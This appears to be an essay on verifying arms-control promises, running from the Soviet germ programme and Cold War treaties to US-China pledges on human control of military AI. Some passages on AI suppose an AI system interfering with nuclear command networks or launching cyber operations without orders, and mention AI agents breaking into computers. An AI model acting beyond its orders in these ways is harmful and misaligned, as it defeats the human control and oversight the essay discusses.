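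The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian drugs and vaccines, while the military continued to run its own laboratories. By most estimates the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said a plant he had directed in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production.

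In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but could not prove it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, thought the meat story plausible, and in 1988 he hosted Soviet doctors who came to America to defend it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk to map where the victims had been on the day of the release, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They published the proof in 1994.

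Years of friendly contact between scientists did not expose the programme, and some of that contact helped to conceal it. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, changed Western governments' minds. He ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Pasechnik defected about 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. If that was the average time to discovery, the chance of discovery was 1 in 16 each year, and *w* had to be at least 8/9 for the promise to hold. Even this overstates how much Moscow had to fear, because American officials suspected a breach from 1980 but the United States never restarted its own programme in response.

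The United States kept its promise because it had already decided it didn't want germ weapons. Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, three years before the convention. He had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers worried that developing cheap germ weapons would show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale.

Many Soviet officials did not believe him and assumed that the American programme had gone underground. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, later suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding false information to Moscow through a double agent. If he is right, this was an extraordinary mistake, but Soviet suspicion would have been hard to remove anyway, because the Americans had no agreed way to show that they had stopped.

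From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies.

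### The withdrawals of 1991

Unchecked promises worked much better in the autumn of 1991. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and officials in Washington worried about who would end up with the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He urged Moscow to do the same, but did not make his own withdrawals depend on it.

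Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list, and Yeltsin added to it in January 1992. The two sides took about 17,000 weapons out of service, according to a common estimate. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

The two governments could move quickly because neither had to inspect anything or give up much that it wanted. The American weapons were meant to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany, but by then Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Moscow wanted its warheads back on Russian soil before the republics became independent, and it had moved the short-range ones there by May 1992.

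The two governments never exchanged figures for how many weapons they started with or destroyed. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, while Russia says it has kept nearly all of them. Outside estimates of the short-range warheads Russia still has run from about 1,000 to 2,000, and nobody outside the Russian government can say which of these it should have destroyed. In 1991 this uncertainty seemed acceptable in exchange for getting so many weapons away from a collapsing state, but it mattered more once the two countries were enemies again.

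### A belief that both sides can state

In Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This is the best-known shared statement about nuclear weapons. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it together for the first time. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Three days into the invasion, President Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert, and Russian officials repeatedly made nuclear threats in the following years.

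Russia has not violated the statement, because it has not fought a nuclear war. A leader can believe that nobody would win such a war and still threaten one, since the threat works through his opponent's fear. The statement sets no rules on threats, alerts or the size of arsenals, so a government can violate it only by starting a nuclear war.

When Reagan and Gorbachev declared in Geneva in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," the statement had some value because they were beginning a series of meetings and went on to eliminate a class of missiles. Five nuclear powers, including Russia and the United States, repeated the statement in January 2022, but no similar talks or disarmament followed. Russia publicly reaffirmed it that November, which gave other governments a text to quote when they objected to nuclear threats. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine,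 but fear of the consequences is a more plausible explanation than the statement.

### Human control, in Lima and in Shenzhen

The American and Chinese pledges on AI are also promises without inspection. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point.

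Two years later, on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around a three-way summit with Putin. The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting did not match. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him. China's official account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

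| Account | Key words | Weapons covered | Who is said to have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear | Both leaders |
| Bessent, 2026 | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | All | Both leaders |
| Bessent, same interview | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | All, but only for "major" actions | Both leaders |
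| Xinhua, 2026 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | None named | Xi, on what both countries should do |

Xinhua attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone, and its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or how they would apply. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a rule about weapons.

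Each government could keep its own version of the promise while breaking the other's. Suppose a Chinese officer launches a swarm of drones that choose their own targets but that he can recall at any time. China could say the drones remained under human control, but by Bessent's account they might well be acting autonomously in a major military action. Or suppose an American company's AI agents break into another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face attack. People would then have lost control of an AI system, which Xi warned against, but no military decision would have been involved.

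The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a Track II dialogue in 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the American and Chinese teams chose to write parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the teams had not agreed on a shared glossary, and that the Chinese experts were developing an idea of "meaningful human control" that was missing from the American terms.

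Official definitions are just as loose. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start, which hardly any army would want. Both countries also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

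### What a breach would look like

Leaders want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, which gives them an obvious reason to keep the nuclear pledge. The United States had made a similar promise on its own in 2022, and Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Britain and France have issued similar statements. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting a machine decide to launch, although they have made no formal commitment.

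The reason to break the Lima pledge would be fear of a surprise attack that killed the leadership before it could order retaliation. The Soviet Union feared such an attack in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, it could transfer the power to launch to a few duty officers in a bunker. Its designers considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, when the nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it from conversations with Russian specialists. If the designers had left the officers out, satellites would not have shown it. The pledge is therefore safest while neither side fears a surprise attack, and that fear depends much more on missiles and defences than on the pledge's wording.

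The pledge also leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems on which a president bases that decision. If software wrongly reports an incoming attack and he has ten minutes to respond, the error may determine what he decides. The American promise of 2022 was wider because it also required people to take part in the steps that inform the president's decision. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended in May that officials and experts discuss AI in nuclear operations at working level, and this gap would be a sensible place to start.

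The pledge Bessent described is harder to keep, because taking people out of conventional combat can bring an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

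The rule about "any military decisions" may already be out of date if taken literally. Many warships carry guns that can detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to give these up, so the promise must really be about "major" actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has said what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

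Even if an officer confirms every strike, his confirmation might mean little. If a system proposes 600 targets in an hour and one officer reviews them all, he has six seconds for each, which is too short to check the evidence. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation when they are busy. From outside, an officer who presses a button every six seconds looks the same as one who has studied each target. A rival could tell them apart only through a defector, a leak or captured equipment.

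Cyber operations would be harder still. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. If that happened, the pledge could make the incident channel less useful. Washington could best reassure Beijing by saying that an AI system had acted without orders. But if the system belonged to the military, saying so would also admit that the United States had broken its promise, so officials might delay or say nothing. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that an accident reported promptly does not count as a breach.

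Bessent argued that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right about nuclear launch, since a government gains little by handing that decision to a machine. But in a war between armies that both use AI, waiting for officers to decide could make one side slower and cause it to lose, so each would have to trust that the other was still waiting too. The Soviet germ programme went undetected for years although it needed factories and tens of thousands of people. Removing the officer from a targeting system could take only a software change, which would probably be harder to detect.

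## Why inspection is hard to agree

Inspectors with free access would have had a much better chance than satellites of finding the Soviet biological weapons programme. They could also settle many doubts about whether a state is keeping its promises. Yet rivals rarely agree to inspection, or to any limits on their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output, and ask why states do not negotiate the same result at lower cost.

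Inspection that is intrusive enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an inspector who searches a base for forbidden weapons also learns how soldiers guard it and what other weapons it holds. The difficulty of reaching agreement is usually explained by each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole explanation, since a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look.

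### The monitor and the state that might arm

In their model, two states dispute something divisible, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in every round. One state might arm, and the other monitors it. At the start of each round, the monitor either begins a conflict or proposes a division. "Conflict" covers sanctions, air strikes, invasion and a counter-build-up, all expensive ways for the monitor to protect its position. If the monitor makes an offer, the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. Refusing also leads to conflict. A state that accepts can then spend the round trying to arm. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once, and the monitor has to offer it more from then on. If it fails, the attempt stays secret unless the monitor detects it.

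Without a deal, the state that might arm keeps trying to do so and refuses inspectors, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Under a deal, that state stops trying to arm, and the monitor gives it a larger share in return. In a *closed deal*, the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. In an *open deal*, the other state cooperates by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting on its own forces.

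| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's | 0.9 |
| *k* | Cost of trying to arm for one round | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one round's attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt | To be worked out |
| *N* | What the future is worth to the arming state once it is armed | 9 |
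| *V* | What the future is worth to it if there is no deal | 3.74 |
| *P* | What the future is worth to it after the monitor catches it cheating | 3.74 |
| *S* | The surplus: what a deal is worth to both states together, beyond what they would get if it collapsed | 0.53 |
| *M* | What conflict is worth to the monitor while its inspectors have access | 5.7 or 6 |

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 states that a closed deal is possible if and only if

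δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*

The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating for one round, which is the chance of success times the gain from being armed, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. *S* is the most the monitor can threaten to take away, because the monitor would rather have no deal than offer more. The square bracket is the chance that the deal ends, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the weapon, or because the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

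An open deal has to meet two conditions, which make up Proposition 3. The first is the same inequality, with the higher τ that inspection allows. (If inspection makes conflict more attractive to the monitor than having no deal, it would punish a cheat by starting one, and *P* and *S* then have to come from the values of that conflict.) The second condition is

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

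The right-hand side is everything the two states can share, now and in the future. The left-hand side adds up what they could get by leaving the agreement. The monitor could use what its inspectors had learned to begin a conflict in the next round, which is worth δ*M*. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which accounts for the terms in *k*, *N* and *V*. The 1 is the current round, which they have already divided. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

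### A worked illustration

With δ at 0.9, the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Suppose that conflict without inspection is worth 5 to the monitor and 3 to the other state. If they make no deal, the other state will try to arm in every round until it succeeds. Its attempts will use up about 0.53 of the total, and the prospect of success makes its position worth 3.74. The monitor tolerates the arming because it keeps the remaining 5.74, which is more than it would get from conflict.

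A deal would save the surplus of 0.53. One round of cheating has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 3.74) − 0.1, or about 0.37. Losing the surplus from the next round onwards would take away 0.9 × 0.53, or about 0.47. To deter cheating, the chance that it ends the deal must therefore be at least 79 per cent (0.37/0.47). Cheating succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and success reveals it, so the monitor has to detect about 77 per cent of the failed attempts.

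Weapons that take longer to develop are much easier to limit. If the chance of success is 5 per cent per round instead of 10, the gain from cheating is only 0.17. The surplus rises to 0.69, because a longer effort to arm would waste more. The monitor then needs to detect only about 24 per cent of attempts, which it may be able to do with satellites and no inspectors.

If only inspectors can reach 77 per cent with the faster weapon, the inspected state could expel them and resume arming, so the deal must leave it with at least 4.15. The monitor must get at least the 5.74 it would have without a deal, or *M*, its value from conflict after the inspections, if that is higher. The two minimums fit within the 10 available only if *M* is no more than about 5.85. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the monitor's value from conflict from 5 to 5.7, the minimums add up to 9.89 and a deal is possible.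 If they raise it to 6, the minimums add up to 10.15 and the deal fails. The inspected state would know that its rival could do better by exploiting the inspections than by keeping its side of the bargain.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspectors learn nothing that would help in a conflict, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slowly the monitor would respond. With near-perfect inspection, the monitor would see an attempt to arm almost as soon as it began. It could then respond at least as well as if it had never made a deal, and both states would have saved money in the meantime.

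This differs from the last section, where a sufficiently decisive weapon made restraint hopeless, because the assumptions are different. There, neither state could offer the other anything in return for holding back, and a state that cheated gained a year's head start. Coe and Vaynman let a state offer a better division in return for restraint, and they assume rounds so short that little arming can happen in any one of them.

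The assumption of short rounds matters because a deal is "always" possible only when the monitor can react before its rival has had much chance to finish. If the chance of success in the illustration were 50 per cent a round, the monitor would begin a conflict rather than tolerate arming, and a deal would save 2. But one round of cheating would gain the rival 2.6, and the monitor could take away at most 1.8, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

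### Which secrets are close to the weapons

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see and what else the state keeps nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for a nuclear bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce the material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without going anywhere else. Turning the material into a weapon is a small enough job to do on many military bases, and a government could disguise it as testing of ordinary explosives. Enforcing a ban on that step would mean opening all those bases to inspectors.

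According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme followed this pattern. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that access to the bases might also have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused any deal that required it.

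Inspectors also reveal much more about a country where the army owns the relevant factories and the government hides the condition of both than about one with a free press and civilian-owned factories, where they reveal little. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extended the model so that both states could arm and each could inspect the other. They found that a severe trade-off for either state was enough to prevent a deal.

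### Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

Spies and satellites could not have replaced the inspectors. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. By 2002 American analysts had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they presumed Iraq was hiding them because it had done so before.

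Thorough inspection would have put Saddam in danger. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam slept in palaces that were big enough to hide a weapons laboratory, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites, and that in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the risk to the regime. Most senior American officials, however, assumed that he was hiding weapons.

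In principle, an impartial inspectorate avoids the trade-off, because it tells the monitoring state only whether the other state is complying. The CIA's infiltration of the UN teams gave Iraq good reason to doubt that they would pass on nothing else.

Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off is too confident. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, they visited palaces, and their chief, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had generally given them prompt access. The United States still invaded four months later. After years of evasion, perhaps nothing the inspectors found could have reassured Washington. But a 1998 law had also made it American policy to support removing Saddam's regime, and no inspection could satisfy a government that wanted him gone for other reasons.

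### Battleships and armies

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of warships, but neither provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that inspecting the numbers of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but thought they would make little difference.

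The Admiralty may have been too relaxed. After Japan left the treaties in the 1930s, it worked behind screens to build two battleships larger than any other navy's. American intelligence underestimated the ships and their guns for years, although Japan could not hide that it was building battleships.

Armies and air forces were harder to count. A country with conscription could call up trained men within days. Aircraft had both civilian and military uses, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched for this, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain and France thought those inspections had worked, but the German military began secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union in the mid-1920s, while the inspectors were still in Germany.

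Britain refused to accept inspectors on its own territory because they would have discovered that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty was relying on other countries not to know this. Ministers feared that if France saw "the nakedness of the land", it would stop believing in Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to help defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

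In the records they searched, Coe and Vaynman found little support for one alternative explanation, that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

### From the Freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately did not want the inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads worked and how they would get past defences. But the officials also thought they could not confirm Soviet compliance without inspections.

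Eight years later the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Neither agreement used inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means, the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence tools that monitor a state without its cooperation. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers, whereas the Freeze would have limited missiles.

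SALT I was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms, but relying on satellites still took some cooperation. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which included satellites, and not to deliberately hide things in ways that would prevent verification.

Coe and Vaynman say that satellites made the difference between the Freeze and SALT I. Their appendix exaggerates the contrast by dating SALT I to 1979 and describing the launch of American spy satellites as the change in the intervening years. The agreements date from 1972, and an American satellite had first photographed Soviet territory in August 1960. After 1964, satellites revealed more and officials trusted them more. Soviet parity in long-range missiles, which helps explain the timing of the ABM Treaty, is also relevant, since Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the Freeze would have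 left Moscow behind, but it does not explain why the two sides chose to count silos.

### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites alone could not monitor intermediate-range missiles, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over them from 1981 to 1983 and again from 1985 to 1987. According to Coe and Vaynman, the first round failed because both sides thought inspection would reveal too much. The United States asked for inspections at any time and place, which the Soviet Union regarded as permission to spy.

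American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own inspection proposal, which would have exposed work on stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed it "Fruit Loops", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

One of the hardest problems was that the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty would ban, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which it would allow, and both came from the same factory. Opening the missiles' canisters to check would have revealed secrets about the SS-25. During the second round, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and showed little else. The United States could then drop its demand to inspect any site and ask instead for permanent monitoring of one factory. Its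 officials understood that the Soviets might still hide some violations.

The Soviet leadership was changing its mind as well. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections for the parallel talks on conventional forces. The head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians overruled him. By 1987 Moscow was offering to let inspectors into missile factories, further than Washington now wanted to go, though some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs.

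Coe and Vaynman treat this as a change in how Soviet leaders judged the trade-off, but the people judging it had also changed. The secrets in Soviet factories were presumably worth about as much to the Americans in 1986 as in 1983, but the new leaders thought that inspections would mainly embarrass the army, and they were willing to overrule it. If we infer that a government judged the trade-off to be mild just because it accepted inspectors, nothing could prove the theory wrong. Testing it requires evidence from before the decision, such as the X-ray scanner. The Politburo vote mostly doesn't provide that.

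In the first round, too, the two sides disagreed less about inspection than about whether the United States should put any such missiles in Europe and whether British and French missiles should count. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise on numbers during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive.

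### Upheaval, hawks and the search for advantage

Vaynman returned to the 1987 treaty in *Enemies in Agreement*. She still treats exposure to a rival's spies as a drawback of monitoring, but asks why governments accept it at some times and not at others. She thinks upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass protest, can open the way to agreement in two ways. Governments that have relied on an informal understanding may *hedge* by writing it down, with light monitoring. Those that expected cheating may take the *risk* described earlier and agree to a deal with strict monitoring.

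Invented numbers can illustrate when a government would risk a deal. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the government, and inspection exposes secrets, a loss of 0.5 whether or not its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 5 without inspectors but only 1 with them, because they give early warning. At a 10 per cent chance that the rival will comply, an inspected deal is worth −1.1, so the government signs nothing. If upheaval raises the chance to 50 per cent, an inspected deal is worth 0.5, while one without inspectors is worth −1.

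Officials on both sides had such doubts. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over how much inspection to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Republican losses in the 1986 elections and Reagan's falling popularity after the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved secret arms sales to Iran.

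But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders during the first round, when Brezhnev died in November 1982, and again in February 1984, and neither change produced an agreement. Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev's rise from these earlier successions, and Gorbachev did replace many more senior officials. Still, if so much depends on who the new leader is and what he plans, upheaval alone is not enough to produce an agreement.

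Economic trouble is another possible cause. Clary argues in *The politics of peace* that economic crises push leaders to conciliate their rivals unless others in the government can block them. Gorbachev fits this argument because he faced a failing economy and could overrule his generals.

American politics explains less of the change between the two rounds. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines why presidents with dovish reputations find it harder than hawks to make a credible case for arms reductions. Reagan was a hawk, and the Senate approved his treaty by 93 votes to 5, but he was already a hawk when the talks failed in 1983.

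Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition is mostly a result of inspection revealing secrets. If it revealed none, a president could give the hawks as many inspectors as they asked for. That would satisfy only the hawks whose real complaint is cheating. The followers of Gray described earlier would object to parity however well inspectors could check it.

A government may also prefer to keep competing because it expects to win. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes the common view that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was based on a shared idea of strategic stability. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty that recognises its lead. That would be right if both sides agreed on who was going to win, as they do in Coe and Vaynman's model, where each state knows everything about the other except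 whether it is secretly arming. In the illustration, a deal saves only 0.53. If each state overestimates by 0.3 what it would get without a deal, together they will demand 10.07, which is 0.07 more than there is to divide, and inspection cannot make up the difference.

In the SALT talks, disagreement over inspection was hard to distinguish from each side's pursuit of advantage. In 1970 the two sides discussed banning missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The Americans, who had already tested theirs, proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with inspectors. The Soviets, who had not, proposed a ban on production and deployment without inspectors, which would have left them free to test. Each proposal suited the side that made it, and the talks produced no ban. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted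 itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse. When talks fail over inspection, the reason may therefore be that one side did not want an agreement.

The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in 2026 (The Moscow Times, *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, 2026). Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must want a deal before inspection can become the obstacle. In his view, today's leaders have not experienced anything as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. He adds that each government fears that seeming eager for arms control will lead its rival to demand concessions elsewhere, as Russia might over Ukraine.

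### Do the cases separate the explanations?

Several things changed at once between the failures and the successes.

| Failure and success | What changed in monitoring | What changed in politics | What changed in the military balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies and aircraft against large warships, between the wars | Rivals could count warships without inspectors | Little, as the same governments discussed both | Little, though the naval limits fixed Japan's inferiority |
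| The Freeze (1964) and SALT I (1972) | Satellites improved, and the limits moved to launchers | New leaders in both countries | The Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1981–83 and 1985–87 | Narrower inspections and the X-ray scanner | Gorbachev took power | American missiles arrived in Europe, so a ban would now remove them |

The two Cold War pairs cannot show which change mattered most. Upheaval, parity and better monitoring all predict SALT I, and the arrival of American missiles gave Moscow a reason to want the 1987 treaty whatever its leaders thought of inspectors. The interwar comparison is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the politics and the balance of power were much the same for ships as for armies.

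The test-ban talks of 1963 offer an even closer comparison. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to end all nuclear tests. A small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who suspected espionage, offered two or three. They could not agree, so that summer they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The leaders and the military balance were the same for both kinds of test, so the difficulty of checking is the most likely reason they left out underground tests. Kennedy also needed the votes of senators who distrusted Moscow, but those senators were also worried about cheating underground. Both countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

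## What nuclear treaties restrained, and how they ended

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by about 83 per cent since its peak in 1986. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts the total in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 were left in January 2026.

A large part of the fall in nuclear stockpiles did not depend on treaties, though they get much of the credit. The American stockpile shrank from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986, when no treaty required it to shrink. The uninspected withdrawals of 1991 took about 17,000 American and Soviet weapons out of service. Treaties between the two countries limited missiles, launchers and the warheads mounted on them, but none has required either side to dismantle a warhead.

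The number of warheads available for use is rising, even though the world total is still falling. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 9,745 available warheads, 141 more than a year earlier and 473 more than at the low point in 2017. The world total fell by 144 in 2025 because the stock of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement shrank by 285. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

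### What New START limited and how inspectors checked it

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It came into force on 5 February 2011 and gave the two sides seven years to meet three limits. The table compares those limits with figures from an early exchange between the two governments and from the last one before Russia suspended the treaty.

| | Limit | US, March 2012 | Russia, March 2012 | US, September 2022 | Russia, September 2022 |
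|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 812 | 494 | 659 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,040 | 881 | 800 | 759 |

(Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real numbers were somewhat higher.)

Under the START treaty of 1991, the two sides assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and counted the launchers. Under New START, they counted the warheads actually deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts told them how many warheads it carried. The hosts then showed them the front of the missile with the warheads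 covered, so that the inspectors could count them without learning much about their design.

Ten visits a year can deter a good deal of cheating. Suppose a state secretly adds warheads to 40 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors check one missile at random on each visit. Each check has a 90 per cent chance of missing the altered missiles, so the chance that all ten miss them is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The inspectors therefore have a 65 per cent chance of catching the state within a year and an 88 per cent chance within two.

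The two governments also used their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to tell each other when they moved, launched or retired a weapon. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that they exchanged over 2,300 of these notices in little more than the treaty's first year. By February 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections.

### Signing what a state already meant to do

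Russia was below the warhead limit in 2012, six years before the deadline, so it could have complied with that part of the treaty without removing any warheads.

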